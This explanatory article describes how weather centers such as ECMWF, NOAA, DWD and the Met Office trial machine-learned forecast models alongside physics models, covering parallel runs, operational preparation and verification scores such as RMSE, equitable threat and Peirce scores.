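# Running machine-learned weather forecasts in parallel with physics models before operational use

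## How a weather forecast is made and what a learned model replaces

Weather services produce most of their forecasts with computer models. A model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates its state hours or days later. Since the 1950s, the models in routine use have done this by stepping equations of atmospheric motion forward in time, now on supercomputers. Meteorologists call this method numerical weather prediction, and a model that uses it is a physics model.

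A learned model does the same job, but its developers fit its parameters to decades of past weather data instead of deriving them from equations. Since 2023 several weather centers have run learned models beside their physics models and scored both on the same weather, which is called a parallel run. They have since made some of these learned models operational, meaning that the center produces the forecasts on a fixed schedule with round-the-clock support and offers them as an official product. The main cases are the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization that forecasts for its member states; the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service; the German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD); and the UK Met Office.

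### From observations to a public warning

The forecast model is one step in a process that begins with observations. Satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, or signals from which a center can work these out. For example, centers infer air temperature from the radiation that satellite instruments record, because gases in the air affect that radiation in ways that depend on temperature and humidity. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its physics system after quality control.

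Even so, the observations have gaps over the oceans, over remote land and high in the atmosphere. The Met Office's *Using a computer model to make a forecast* describes how centers fill these gaps by combining the observations with a forecast of conditions in between. This process, called data assimilation, produces the analysis, which is the best estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. ECMWF's version searches for the state whose development over several hours best fits both the observations and a short forecast from the previous run. The next forecast starts from that analysis, its first hours are used in the following analysis, and the cycle repeats throughout the day.

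The forecast model then computes future weather from the analysis. Its raw output contains systematic errors, such as winds that are too strong at a particular station. The next step, post-processing, applies statistical corrections based on comparing past forecasts with what instruments later recorded. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, fitted corrections of this kind for wind forecasts at more than 9,000 stations worldwide.

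National weather services then combine ECMWF's products with their own systems and expertise (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026, *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*), and their forecasters decide what to tell the public. In Britain, the Chief Meteorologist on shift decides when and where to issue a severe weather warning after consulting other meteorologists and experts. The Met Office colors each warning yellow, amber or red according to the likely impact of the weather and the likelihood of that impact. In Germany, Renate Hagedorn, vice-president of DWD, says in the press release announcing the service's learned model that human advice remains decisive in critical situations (*Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). DWD and ECMWF also publish output from their learned models as open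 data, so anyone can use it without a forecaster's interpretation.

### How a physics model computes the weather

DWD's ICON is a typical physics model. It divides the globe into about 2.9 million triangular cells, each roughly 13 km across, with many levels of air above each one. For every cell and level it stores the wind, the pressure, the density of the air, and the amounts of water vapor, cloud, rain and ice. The equations of motion give the rate at which each quantity changes, based on the values there and in the neighboring cells. The computer uses these rates to update every cell over a short interval, then repeats the calculation. The interval has to be minutes or less at this grid spacing to keep the calculation stable, so a forecast for a week ahead takes thousands of steps.

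ICON's 13 km grid cells are too large to represent individual gusts, raindrops or most thunderstorm updrafts, so the model uses approximate formulas, called parameterizations, for turbulence, convection, the formation of cloud and rain, and radiation. In *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify these formulas as a source of error in physics models and say that the computing power needed to solve the equations limits how fine a grid a center can use.

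### How a learned model computes the weather

A learned model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters (36.7 million in GraphCast, for example), and it contains no equations of motion. Its developers set those parameters by training on a reanalysis, a consistent set of analyses of past decades that a center makes by running one fixed version of its physics and assimilation system over archived observations. Most learned weather models use ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. The network therefore learns from data that a physics model helped produce. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, told CBS News that learned models owe much of their gain in skill to training on analyses, many of which came from the older physics systems (*NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*).

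Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, describe the procedure for ECMWF's learned model, the AIFS. The network takes two snapshots of the atmosphere as input, one for the present and one for six hours earlier, and returns a snapshot for six hours later:

x(t + 6 h) = F( x(t), x(t − 6 h) )

Each snapshot x contains wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus surface quantities such as temperature at two meters. Training adjusts the parameters of F to reduce a weighted average of the squared differences between its output and the ERA5 values for the same hour. The weights account for the area of each grid cell, keep any one variable from dominating, and decrease with height, so errors in the stratosphere count for little.

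To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input. A ten-day AIFS forecast takes 40 such steps. Errors in early steps carry into later ones, so ECMWF added a second training phase in which the model ran up to 12 steps (72 hours) in a row and training adjusted its parameters using the errors from the whole sequence. A third phase repeated this on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2019 and 2020, the kind of data the model starts from in daily use. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the first operational version was trained on longer records, with ERA5 from 1979 to 2022 followed by operational analyses from 2016 to 2022.

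DWD instead trained its learned model, AICON, on ICON-DREAM, a reanalysis it had made with ICON itself, on the same 13 km mesh and in three-hour steps (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *AICON*). It also left out the multi-step phase. In an experiment at 52 km, a model trained with that phase had lower average error than ICON for many variables, but it weakened features smaller than about 1,000 km. This blurring follows from the squared-error target, because when a storm's position is uncertain, a smooth average of the possible positions gets a smaller penalty than a sharp storm in the wrong place.

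### What the learned model leaves in place

All of these systems still rely on physics models for data assimilation. AIFS forecasts start from the analysis of ECMWF's physics system, AICON forecasts start from the ICON analysis, and NOAA's learned models start from the analyses of its physics models. ECMWF noted in its newsletter in 2026 that a change to its physics system can therefore alter the performance of the AIFS. This dependence also limits how well either model can replace the other if one fails.

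One exception is AI-DOP, a prototype version of the AIFS described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). ECMWF trained it directly on observations, without a reanalysis or an analysis. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows before forecasting, and it can deliver a forecast within minutes of the last data arriving. So far it uses only a limited subset of the observations.

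Even within the forecast step, a learned model replaces only part of the physics model. NOAA's physics model, the GFS, couples separate models of the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and soil, and sea ice, according to NOAA's *Global Forecast System (GFS)*. Its learned counterpart provides the main atmospheric and surface fields at six-hour intervals. ECMWF has been adding variables to the AIFS, and version 1.0 added cloud cover, snowfall, solar radiation, soil moisture and, for the energy industry, wind at 100 meters.

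### Single forecasts, ensembles and the daily cycle

A forecast's lead time is the interval between its start and the time it describes. Skill falls as lead time grows, partly because models are imperfect and partly because the atmosphere amplifies small errors in the starting state. A single, or deterministic, forecast does not show how much its errors might have grown, so centers also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states or model versions. If 40 of 51 ensemble members predict a gale on a stretch of coast, the forecaster can put the chance at roughly 80 percent. ECMWF and the US centers began running ensembles operationally in 1992.

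Learned models can produce ensembles too. NOAA varies the forecasts in its learned ensemble by using the different starting states from its physics ensemble and several sets of network parameters from different points in training (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*).

ECMWF and NOAA start new global forecasts four times a day, at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, and run them out to about two weeks. The schedule is strict because national services and other users use the output to make their own products. It also helps with parallel runs, because two models that start at the same hours and forecast the same days can be scored against the same weather.

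### How learned models arrived

Learned weather models began outside the weather services. In 2022 Ryan Keisler published a neural network that predicted the global atmosphere in six-hour steps, with accuracy close to that of the physics models on some standard measures. The chip maker NVIDIA released FourCastNet the same year. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, followed in 2022 and 2023. All four were trained on ERA5. By 2023 the best were outperforming the leading physics models on many of the usual scores, and they could produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU).

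ECMWF built its own model, the AIFS, and was running a first, coarse version experimentally in October 2023. NOAA took the parameters that Google DeepMind had published for GraphCast and continued the training on its own analyses, writing the training code itself because Google DeepMind had not released any. The current version was trained further on four years of those analyses, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). DWD began with in-house code but dropped it in June 2024 for Anemoi, a software framework that ECMWF and European national services develop together, according to Prill and Jacob's conference presentation *AICON* (2025). The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote a model called FastNet. According to the Met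 Office's *Model Card for FastNet-global*, the next version is based on Anemoi, and the present one is not to be used for operational forecasting or public warnings.

### The systems by name

The names resemble one another because ECMWF, NOAA and DWD each named the learned model after the physics model beside it.

| System | Center | Kind | What it produces | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (Integrated Forecasting System) | ECMWF | physics | 51-member ensemble on a grid of about 9 km, to 15 days | Kocsis and Baran |
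| AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System) | ECMWF | learned | a single forecast and a 51-member ensemble, about 30 km, to 15 days | Kocsis and Baran |
| GFS (Global Forecast System) | NOAA | physics | single forecast, 13 km | Wang and colleagues |
| GEFS (Global Ensemble Forecast System) | NOAA | physics | 31-member ensemble | Wang and colleagues |
| AIGFS | NOAA | learned | single forecast, about 28 km, to 16 days | Wang and colleagues |
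| AIGEFS | NOAA | learned | 31-member ensemble | Wang and colleagues |
| HGEFS (Hybrid GEFS) | NOAA | both | 62 members, GEFS and AIGEFS together | Wang and colleagues |
| ICON | DWD | physics | single global forecast, 13 km, to 180 hours | Prill and Jacob |
| AICON | DWD | learned | single global forecast on the same mesh, in three-hour steps | Göcke and colleagues |
| FastNet | Met Office | learned | experimental single forecast, about 100 km | Met Office |

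The Met Office's physics model is called the Global Model.

### What each kind costs to run

A learned model needs far less computing than a physics model, mainly because it takes a few dozen large steps instead of thousands of small ones. According to NOAA, one 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS and finishes in about 40 minutes, four times faster. Part of the difference comes from the AIGFS grid, which is about twice as coarse. For the ensembles, which Wang and colleagues compare at the same resolution, the AIGEFS needs about 9% of the computing of the GEFS.

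DWD's figures allow a closer comparison of single forecasts because AICON and ICON use the same mesh, although AICON has far fewer vertical levels. Prill and Jacob report that one AICON run uses 0.13 kWh and one ICON run uses 60.24 kWh, more than 450 times as much.

These figures leave out training, as Kleist pointed out to CBS News about NOAA's figures. Training the AIFS took about a week on 64 GPUs. Training AICON used a modest 1.16 MWh, about as much energy as 19 ICON runs. Prill and Jacob estimate that producing the reanalysis it was trained on used 265 MWh, or about 4,400 ICON runs, though DWD also made that dataset for other uses. Producing a fresh analysis for every forecast also still takes computing, whichever model then runs.

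For now, a learned model slightly increases a center's energy use, because the center keeps running its physics model too. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that NOAA does not intend to replace its physics models with learned ones, and DWD still calls ICON the heart of its forecasting system. By DWD's figures, running AICON four times a day for a year would use about 190 kWh, roughly as much as three ICON runs, so energy use is no obstacle to a long parallel run.

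## How a parallel run is set up

Weather centers ran candidate models alongside their operational ones long before learned models appeared. They upgrade their physics models every year or so, and test each new version on live data next to the old one before users depend on it. The Met Office named one recent upgrade of its physics models Parallel Suite 47, after this procedure. Trials of learned models kept much of this practice but changed it where a learned model needs less computing power or behaves differently.

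### How ECMWF upgrades its physics model

ECMWF calls each version of its physics model a cycle and releases one or two a year. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes a nine-to-twelve-month process with three phases, called alpha, beta and release candidate.

In the alpha phase, researchers test each proposed change separately against a control forecast for the most recent summer and winter. They use a coarser grid, so each test takes only 7–9% as much computing as its operational equivalent. They then merge about 100 separate contributions step by step into a single new version. They run that version at full resolution only at the end of the phase, when a test takes 58% as much computing as operations for the single forecast and 92% for the ensemble. ECMWF had little room for such tests in 2018,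 when its forecast production took up about 85% of one of its two computer clusters at the daily peak.

Some faults show up only at full resolution, and testing at that resolution so late makes it hard to tell which of the merged changes caused them. Buizza, Andersson and colleagues (2017) give an example in *The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process*. ECMWF had planned to introduce cycle 43r3 on 14 April 2017, but tests of the merged version in December and January exposed problems. Researchers had to revise changes they had already merged, and the cycle went into use on 11 July.

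In the beta phase, the Forecast Department takes over from the researchers. It runs the whole forecast production chain with the new cycle as an experimental suite, or e-suite, beside the operational suite, or o-suite. Staff first make sure that the e-suite's output matches that of the research experiment bit for bit, to confirm that the transfer has not altered the model. A team that did not develop the changes then evaluates them independently. The analysts who write ECMWF's daily report on its operational forecasts also note where the two suites differ, for better or worse. This takes about two months, and small corrections to the new cycle are still possible.

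In the release candidate phase, ECMWF freezes the new cycle, runs it at or close to real time, and gives users all of its data. The phase lasts one month for an ordinary upgrade and three months for one with large effects on users, such as a finer grid.

By then ECMWF usually has about a year of paired single forecasts from the old and new cycles and about 100 pairs of ensemble forecasts. A working group, with one chair from research and one from forecasting, advises the directors on whether to proceed. ECMWF can adopt a cycle that has little or no effect on scores if it makes the simulated atmosphere more realistic or adds products that users want. On the chosen day ECMWF switches off the old cycle and relabels the e-suite as the o-suite.

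### NOAA's sequence of steps

NOAA follows a similar sequence but divides the work differently. The National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) runs the National Weather Service's models, and the Environmental Modeling Center (EMC) develops them. NCEP/EMC's *HREFv3 Official Evaluation* (2020) gives the dates for one upgrade to the High Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF), which combines several existing fine-grid forecasts into probabilities of heavy rain, severe storms and other hazards.

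| Step | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs begin | 8 April 2020 | EMC starts producing version 3 forecasts routinely |
| Evaluation periods | 4 May to 8 June and 30 June to 21 July 2020 | Evaluators and forecasters compare version 3 with existing forecasts |
| Field recommendations | due 7 August 2020 | Weather Service field staff give their verdict |
| Director's briefing | 28 August 2020 | EMC presents the results and the NCEP director's office approves the upgrade |
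| Code handoff | 11 September 2020 | EMC passes the code to NCEP Central Operations |
| Technical test | planned for about January 2021 | Central Operations tests the system in its own production setting |
| Implementation | planned for February 2021 | Version 3 becomes operational |

The director's office approved the upgrade before the technical test, so it judged forecast quality first and left the engineering for later. The plan allowed about five months for the engineering, from code handoff to implementation, which was slightly longer than the time from the first parallel run to approval.

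The order of evaluation and handover also determines which software the evaluators test. At ECMWF, production staff run the new cycle during the final evaluation, so the evaluation covers the production software too. The HREF evaluation took place before EMC handed over the code, so only the technical test could catch errors introduced in the transfer.

Both procedures assume that the new version will replace the old one. A learned model can become operational while the physics model keeps running, so the comparison can continue afterward.

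### Forecasts of weather that has already happened

A trial of a learned model normally begins with re-forecasts. The center starts the model from archived analyses, forecasts weeks or months that have already passed, and scores the results against what happened. Researchers test physics models this way too, but those models need so much computing that researchers are limited to coarse grids and few cases. Learned models largely remove that limit. ECMWF reported that the learned models it was running from outside developers produced a ten-day forecast in about one minute. At that speed, two forecasts a day for a year would take about 12 hours of computing, and developers could use the full resolution from the start.

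The extra cases matter because a model's performance relative to others can change with the season. AICON began running routinely in September 2025 and became official in March 2026, so live forecasts alone would have covered only autumn and winter. DWD therefore ran re-forecasts back to March 2025, which gave Göcke and colleagues a full year to compare with ICON. AICON's gains in surface forecasts were larger and lasted longer in summer than in winter.

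Mistakes are also easy to fix at this stage. Before adding live forecasts, NOAA built an archive of past forecasts from outside machine-learned models, covering September 2020 to September 2023. It found a minor error in its implementation of GraphCast and regenerated the GraphCast files.

A test on past weather can overstate a learned model's skill. The test period has to lie outside the training data, and the starting states should be no better than those the model will have in daily use. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the Met Office's FastNet that met only the first condition. The team trained FastNet on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1980 to 2021 and tested it on 2022, but they started each test forecast from ERA5, while the Global Model started from the Met Office's own operational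 analysis.

A reanalysis can use observations that arrived after the time it describes, which a live forecast cannot do. Each model was also scored against the dataset it had started from, so the two were judged against different data. FastNet had the lower average error for nearly all variables and lead times, but this setup cannot show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from its starting data. Daub and colleagues say that FastNet needs further testing on forecasts started from operational analyses before the Met Office could confidently use it in operations.

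### Live forecasts from the same analysis

In the next stage, the center tests the learned model by running it every day from the current analysis, which contains only the observations that arrived in time. This also tests the model on weather that had not happened when developers chose it, which matters because they may have tried many versions on the same past year and picked the one that happened to suit that year.

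Most centers start the learned model from the physics model's analysis, so any difference between the two forecasts comes from the forecast models. Comparisons between versions of a physics model can rarely isolate the effect of the forecast model in this way, because a new cycle often changes the assimilation too and so produces its own analysis. In 2018 Buizza and colleagues acknowledged that ECMWF might lack a consistent view of how to interpret scores against analyses when an upgrade changes the analyses.

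*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes how ECMWF ran the AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts as open data. The AIFS became operational 16 months later, but six months after that ECMWF had to issue a corrected version because of a fault in the precipitation forecasts. The version that became operational, 1.0.0, had replaced version 0.2.1 on the day of the handoff. A long live trial provides good evidence about the versions it tested, but weaker evidence about a retrained successor with new output variables.

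Live running is most demanding for AI-DOP because it forecasts without an analysis and so has to handle missing and faulty observations itself. ECMWF's physics system does this for the AIFS. AI-DOP's developers first tested it on past periods with a fixed set of inputs. ECMWF found that in real time it must work with whatever observations have arrived, despite gaps, delays, quality problems and unplanned changes to the observing network. ECMWF adapted the system that processes observations for its operational forecasts to supply AI-DOP as well, and now runs two versions of AI-DOP daily, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km.

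### Outside models and forecasts in arrears

A center can also run a model live without intending to make it operational. ECMWF began doing this in 2023 with three outside models, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, before it offered a learned model of its own. It started them from its own analysis and put the results on its public charts pages beside its operational forecasts, along with charts of the models' scores. In *How AI models are transforming weather forecasting*, ECMWF invited users to report on the models' performance and readiness for operations. It also released software that let anyone run the models with a single command.

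ECMWF later added Aurora, from Microsoft Research, and ran the outside models twice a day until May 2026. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) explains why ECMWF stopped. A two-month test had shown that GraphCast and Aurora would lose accuracy when ECMWF upgraded its physics system in May. Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not forecast precipitation, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to probabilistic models. By then, several weather services were also publishing live forecasts from their own learned models. The experiment had already served its purpose by giving ECMWF early experience of how such forecasts behave and helping prompt it to create the AIFS.

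The Met Office chose a more cautious arrangement for FastNet. Every day it runs both FastNet and the Global Model to forecast sea-level pressure and surface wind for three days. Both models start from the Global Model's analysis, which corrects the mismatch in the 2022 test. The Met Office publishes the results on its *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* page only after it is too late to act on the forecasts.

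Publishing the forecasts after a delay lets the Met Office collect a record of live performance with little risk that someone will plan around an experimental forecast, but people outside the Met Office don't learn whether the forecasts would have arrived on time or helped with a decision. The public comparison also covers only a few variables, leaving out temperature and rain.

### A separate test stream for users

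National weather services and companies collect ECMWF's data automatically, and a renamed file or changed data format can interrupt their work. Forecast scores do not detect these problems, so ECMWF sends out test data from a new version through separate ordering and delivery systems while the operational data continue as usual.

In 2026, ECMWF gave users test files for cycle 50r1 of its physics model and version 2 of the AIFS before introducing both on the same day. The test files had their own version numbers, 80 for the physics model and 105 for the AIFS, so that users could tell them from operational files. ECMWF asked users of the physics model's data to check new and modified parameters, file names, metadata and formats, and to see how the changes affected their software for importing, archiving and displaying the data.

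Once satisfied with their tests, users marked each data feed "Ready to Migrate", and the tested settings went live on implementation day. For feeds without that mark, ECMWF kept the old settings and made only necessary changes. Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues (2026) warned in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that users who had not tested might find files missing. ECMWF also planned to freeze all settings for the last week before the change.

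ECMWF delivers test data in the gaps between operational deliveries, so files can be up to two days late, although the delay usually shrinks as the implementation date approaches. Users can therefore check whether their systems accept the new files, but they learn little about how promptly the files will arrive once the new version is operational. ECMWF also forbids users to put the test data into operational services or share them on social media.

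ECMWF gave users much longer to test the physics upgrade than to test the AIFS. It promised at least two months for the physics upgrade and provided almost 12 weeks, from 19 February to 12 May. For the AIFS, it planned about one working month beginning in late March, but the period began on 14 April and lasted four weeks.

The gap is probably because users had to change more for the physics upgrade, which merged several data streams and renamed files. The AIFS kept its delivery schedule and mainly added wave and snow products. ECMWF's older rule would also give an ordinary upgrade of a physics model four weeks. The short period is little indication of how thoroughly ECMWF had evaluated the forecasts, because it held its webinar on the scores of both new systems in February, well before the AIFS test stream opened.

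ECMWF ran version 2 of the AIFS beside version 1, so this parallel run compared the new version with another learned model as well as with a physics model. The first AIFS trial had compared a learned model only with a physics model.

### Round-the-clock running at DWD

A model can pass all of these tests while its developers are looking after it, so DWD added a stage to find out whether AICON would also run without them. On 2 September 2025, DWD began what it calls technical operations, in which its operators ran AICON on a fixed schedule under round-the-clock supervision. Official use began six months later. In the meantime, forecasters compared AICON with ICON and other models almost every day, and the operators gained experience with the system before weather warnings depended on it.

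Göcke and colleagues describe how DWD prepared AICON for operational use. They had built the model with Anemoi, which offers many options that researchers need but a production system does not. DWD rewrote the inference code, the program that loads the trained parameters and computes a forecast. The new code left out every unused feature, so less could fail and colleagues had less to check. Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person had to review most software changes.

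DWD then packed the model into a container, a bundle that holds a program and all the other software it needs. The same container runs on the development, test and operational machines, so an updated software library on one of them cannot change the forecasts unnoticed. It also lets DWD track exactly which version is in use. AICON was the first part of DWD's forecasting chain to run in a container, and DWD is now considering containers for its physics models.

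DWD provided redundant machines, so that a single failure would not stop the forecast, and enough spare computing capacity to catch up after a delay. It also set up continuous monitoring of production and prepared backup systems. Staff on duty control all of these components around the clock, when the developers may be unavailable, so DWD wrote full documentation and troubleshooting procedures for the staff.

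Much of the remaining work was connecting AICON to DWD's existing systems. DWD linked the model to its operational databases, its post-processing and the standard software it uses to score forecasts. It also created the data streams needed to display AICON in NinJo, the program its forecasters use to view weather data. A research model doesn't need these links, but DWD's forecasters had to see AICON in their usual software to judge it in their daily work.

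DWD gave up bit-for-bit reproducibility, a standard safeguard for physics models. A center that repeats a physics forecast with the same software and inputs can expect exactly the same numbers, to the last digit the computer stores. Even the smallest difference therefore means that the code, the settings or the machine has changed. ECMWF relies on this check when a new cycle passes from research to production.

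Neural networks do not normally reproduce their results exactly. They run on hardware that performs many calculations at once, and the order in which partial results are added can vary from run to run. Because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Göcke and colleagues also mention non-deterministic algorithms and changes in random seeds. DWD could have removed these sources of variation, but it judged that the benefit did not justify the very large amount of computing required. ECMWF's AIFS has the same limitation, and ECMWF tells users who run the model themselves that they cannot exactly reproduce an official forecast.

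The container holds the software constant, which makes up for part of the loss but does not restore the check. When two AICON runs differ slightly, DWD has to judge whether the difference is small enough to be ordinary variation, whereas an operator of a physics model would know at once that something had changed. Anyone who later wants to examine the forecast behind a particular warning will need the stored output, because a new run would give a close copy at best.

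## Scoring single forecasts against the physics model

A parallel run gives a center two sets of forecasts for the same days. Verification, the systematic scoring of forecasts, measures how far each set was from the weather that followed. The result depends on which score the center uses and which data it treats as the truth.

### Scores for temperature, wind and pressure

For quantities such as temperature, centers compare the forecast value f with the true value o at many points and average the result. Each point has a weight w for the share of the area it represents, and the weights add up to one. The bias is the average error. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is a typical size of the error, whatever its sign:

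bias = Σ w (f − o)

RMSE = √( Σ w (f − o)² )

A model that is 2 degrees too warm on half the days and 2 degrees too cold on the rest has a bias of zero and an RMSE of 2 degrees. RMSE squares each error, so one error of 6 degrees adds as much as nine errors of 2 degrees. RMSE favors smooth forecasts. It also favors AICON, AIFS Single and the AIGFS, because their developers trained them to reduce squared error.

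RMSE also depends on how variable the weather is. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, gives an RMSE of 2.74 degrees for ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts in the US Midwest and 4.74 degrees in Siberia, where temperatures stray further from normal. The anomaly correlation allows for this by comparing departures from c, the normal value for the place and date:

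ACC = Σ w (f − c)(o − c) / √( Σ w (f − c)² × Σ w (o − c)² )

A score of 1 means the forecast had the pattern of departures exactly right, and 0 means it had no relation to what happened. The Midwest forecasts scored 0.88 and the Siberian ones 0.76. The score does not depend on the overall size of the departures, so a forecast that doubled them all would score the same.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface falls below 80%. This surface lies about 5.5 km up, and its shape shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. With this measure, a center can express an improvement as hours of lead time gained.

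### Scores for rain

Rain falls in patches, and an average error says little about whether the forecast put the rain in the right place. Centers therefore ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than 10 mm fell in 24 hours, and count the outcomes. A hit (H) is rain that the model forecast, a miss (M) is rain that it did not forecast, and a false alarm (F) is forecast rain that did not fall. The remaining cases (C) are those where the model correctly forecast no such rain. With N cases in all, the two usual scores are:

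frequency bias = (H + F) / (H + M)

equitable threat score = (H − R) / (H + M + F − R), where R = (H + M)(H + F) / N

The frequency bias is 1 when the model forecasts such rain as often as it occurs. R is the number of hits a model would get by chance if it forecast rain equally often but on random days.

Take an invented example of 1,000 station reports, 100 of which recorded more than 10 mm.

| | Model A | Model B |
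|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 70 |
| Misses | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 30 | 70 |
| Correct "no" forecasts | 870 | 830 |
| Frequency bias | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Equitable threat score | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Peirce skill score | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Model A forecast heavy rain 90 times, so it would get 100 × 90 / 1,000 = 9 hits by chance. Its equitable threat score is (60 − 9) / (60 + 40 + 30 − 9) = 51 / 121, or 0.42. Model B correctly forecast ten more cases of heavy rain but raised 40 more false alarms, so its score is lower.

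The last row reverses the ranking. The Peirce skill score is H / (H + M) − F / (F + C), the share of heavy-rain cases that the model caught minus the share of other cases in which it raised a false alarm. Model B's 70 false alarms lower its score only slightly because they are divided by 900 cases without heavy rain. For rare events, the Peirce score therefore favors a model that forecasts rain too often over one that forecasts it too seldom. DWD published equitable threat scores for AICON, and ECMWF published Peirce scores for AIFS Single, so their rain results are not directly comparable.

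### Building a scorecard

A full comparison produces thousands of scores, which centers arrange in a scorecard, a grid of colored cells. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for version 2 of AIFS Single against version 1.1 covers the 180 forecasts that started at 00 and 12 UTC from January to March 2026. Its rows are variables, including temperature and wind speed at five heights and several near-surface quantities. Its columns are scores for regions such as the tropics, Europe and the Arctic. Each entry has ten cells, one for each lead time from one to ten days. ECMWF fills in the grid twice, scoring the forecasts once against analyses and once against observations.

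Blue means the new version is better and red means it is worse, with stronger color for larger relative differences. One column shows activity, ECMWF's term for how strongly the forecasts depart from normal. It helps readers notice when a model has lowered its RMSE by smoothing its forecasts. That column uses purple for more activity and green for less, because neither is better in itself.

ECMWF frames a cell if the difference is significant at the 99.7% level and masks it in gray if it falls short of 95%. The stricter level is useful because there are so many cells. If two models were equally good, a 95% test would still flag about 250 cells in 5,000, while a 99.7% test would flag about 15. False results also tend to cluster, since a model that scored well by chance on temperature at one height probably did so at the next. All the cells are the same size, so wind speed 20 km up, which few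 users need, takes as much space as temperature at two meters.

### Testing differences when forecasts overlap

Because both models forecast the same weather, the usual test works with d, the difference between their scores for each start date. This removes most of the variation that comes from some weeks being harder to forecast than others. With n forecasts, and s as the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is:

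t = mean(d) / (s / √n)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 95% level.

The formula assumes that the n cases are independent, but forecasts that start 12 hours apart describe mostly the same storms. If the learned model did well on one, it probably did well on the next. A common correction replaces n with an effective number of cases:

n′ = n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between consecutive differences. With r = 0.5, 180 forecasts count as only 60 independent ones, and the uncertainty is 1.7 times as large. Without the correction, a center would call too many differences significant.

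Published comparisons handle this correlation unevenly. Göcke and colleagues used one forecast a day for AICON and applied a t-test at the 95% level, but mention no correction for correlation. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, tested rain scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. The differences therefore don't need to follow a bell curve, but the test still assumes they are independent.

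McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem in *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of forecast models, by starting forecasts three days apart. This spacing left a smaller sample of 122 forecasts for a whole year. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from the results and measuring how much the average varied.

### What counts as the truth

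Stations and weather balloons measure the atmosphere directly, but most are on land, with many in Europe and few over the oceans. A thermometer in a valley can also differ from the forecast for its 13 km grid cell even when that forecast matches the cell's average perfectly. Unlike forecast errors, this mismatch does not grow with lead time, so it matters most for short forecasts.

Gaps in rain gauge coverage can hide errors. Göcke and colleagues compared AICON's rainfall for summer 2025 with satellite estimates and found that it produced up to 50% too much rain in the tropical rain belt over the oceans, which gauges on land could not have shown.

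An analysis has a value at every grid point and level, but it contains some of the systematic errors of the center's own physics model, so scoring against it favors forecasts that share those errors. A learned model can benefit too if its developers trained it on the same center's analyses. Scoring against another center's analysis removes some of this advantage. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues scored every model against analyses from five centers, giving each analysis equal weight.

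Göcke and colleagues show how much the choice of reference data can matter. They scored AICON and ICON forecasts from May and June 2026 at the same places, once against station and balloon observations and once against the ICON analysis that both models start from.

| AICON's RMSE compared with ICON's | Against stations and balloons | Against the ICON analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, temperature and humidity above the surface | about 10% lower, but higher at some levels and in some regions | lower by 20% or more |
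| Height of pressure surfaces | a weak point for AICON | still a weak point, but less so |
| Surface variables | almost the same result with either truth | almost the same result with either truth |

They attribute the difference to interpolation. Balloons report at standard pressure levels, which neither model's levels match, so DWD has to estimate the values in between. AICON has 13 levels and ICON has 120, so AICON's estimates span wider gaps. When DWD scores both models against an analysis with the same levels, the interpolation errors largely cancel. In support of this explanation, the surface scores, which need no vertical interpolation, hardly changed, and the effect on temperature was strongest in the upper troposphere, where AICON's levels are furthest from the standard ones.

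Göcke and colleagues therefore recommend scoring against a center's own analysis when models differ in their number of levels. That is reasonable for judging how well the network has learned to forecast. But switching from measurements to the analysis also meant scoring AICON against data closely related to its training data, and the test cannot separate that effect from the effect of removing interpolation error. A user who needs the wind at a particular height still gets the interpolation error, so the smaller gain is the relevant one for that user.

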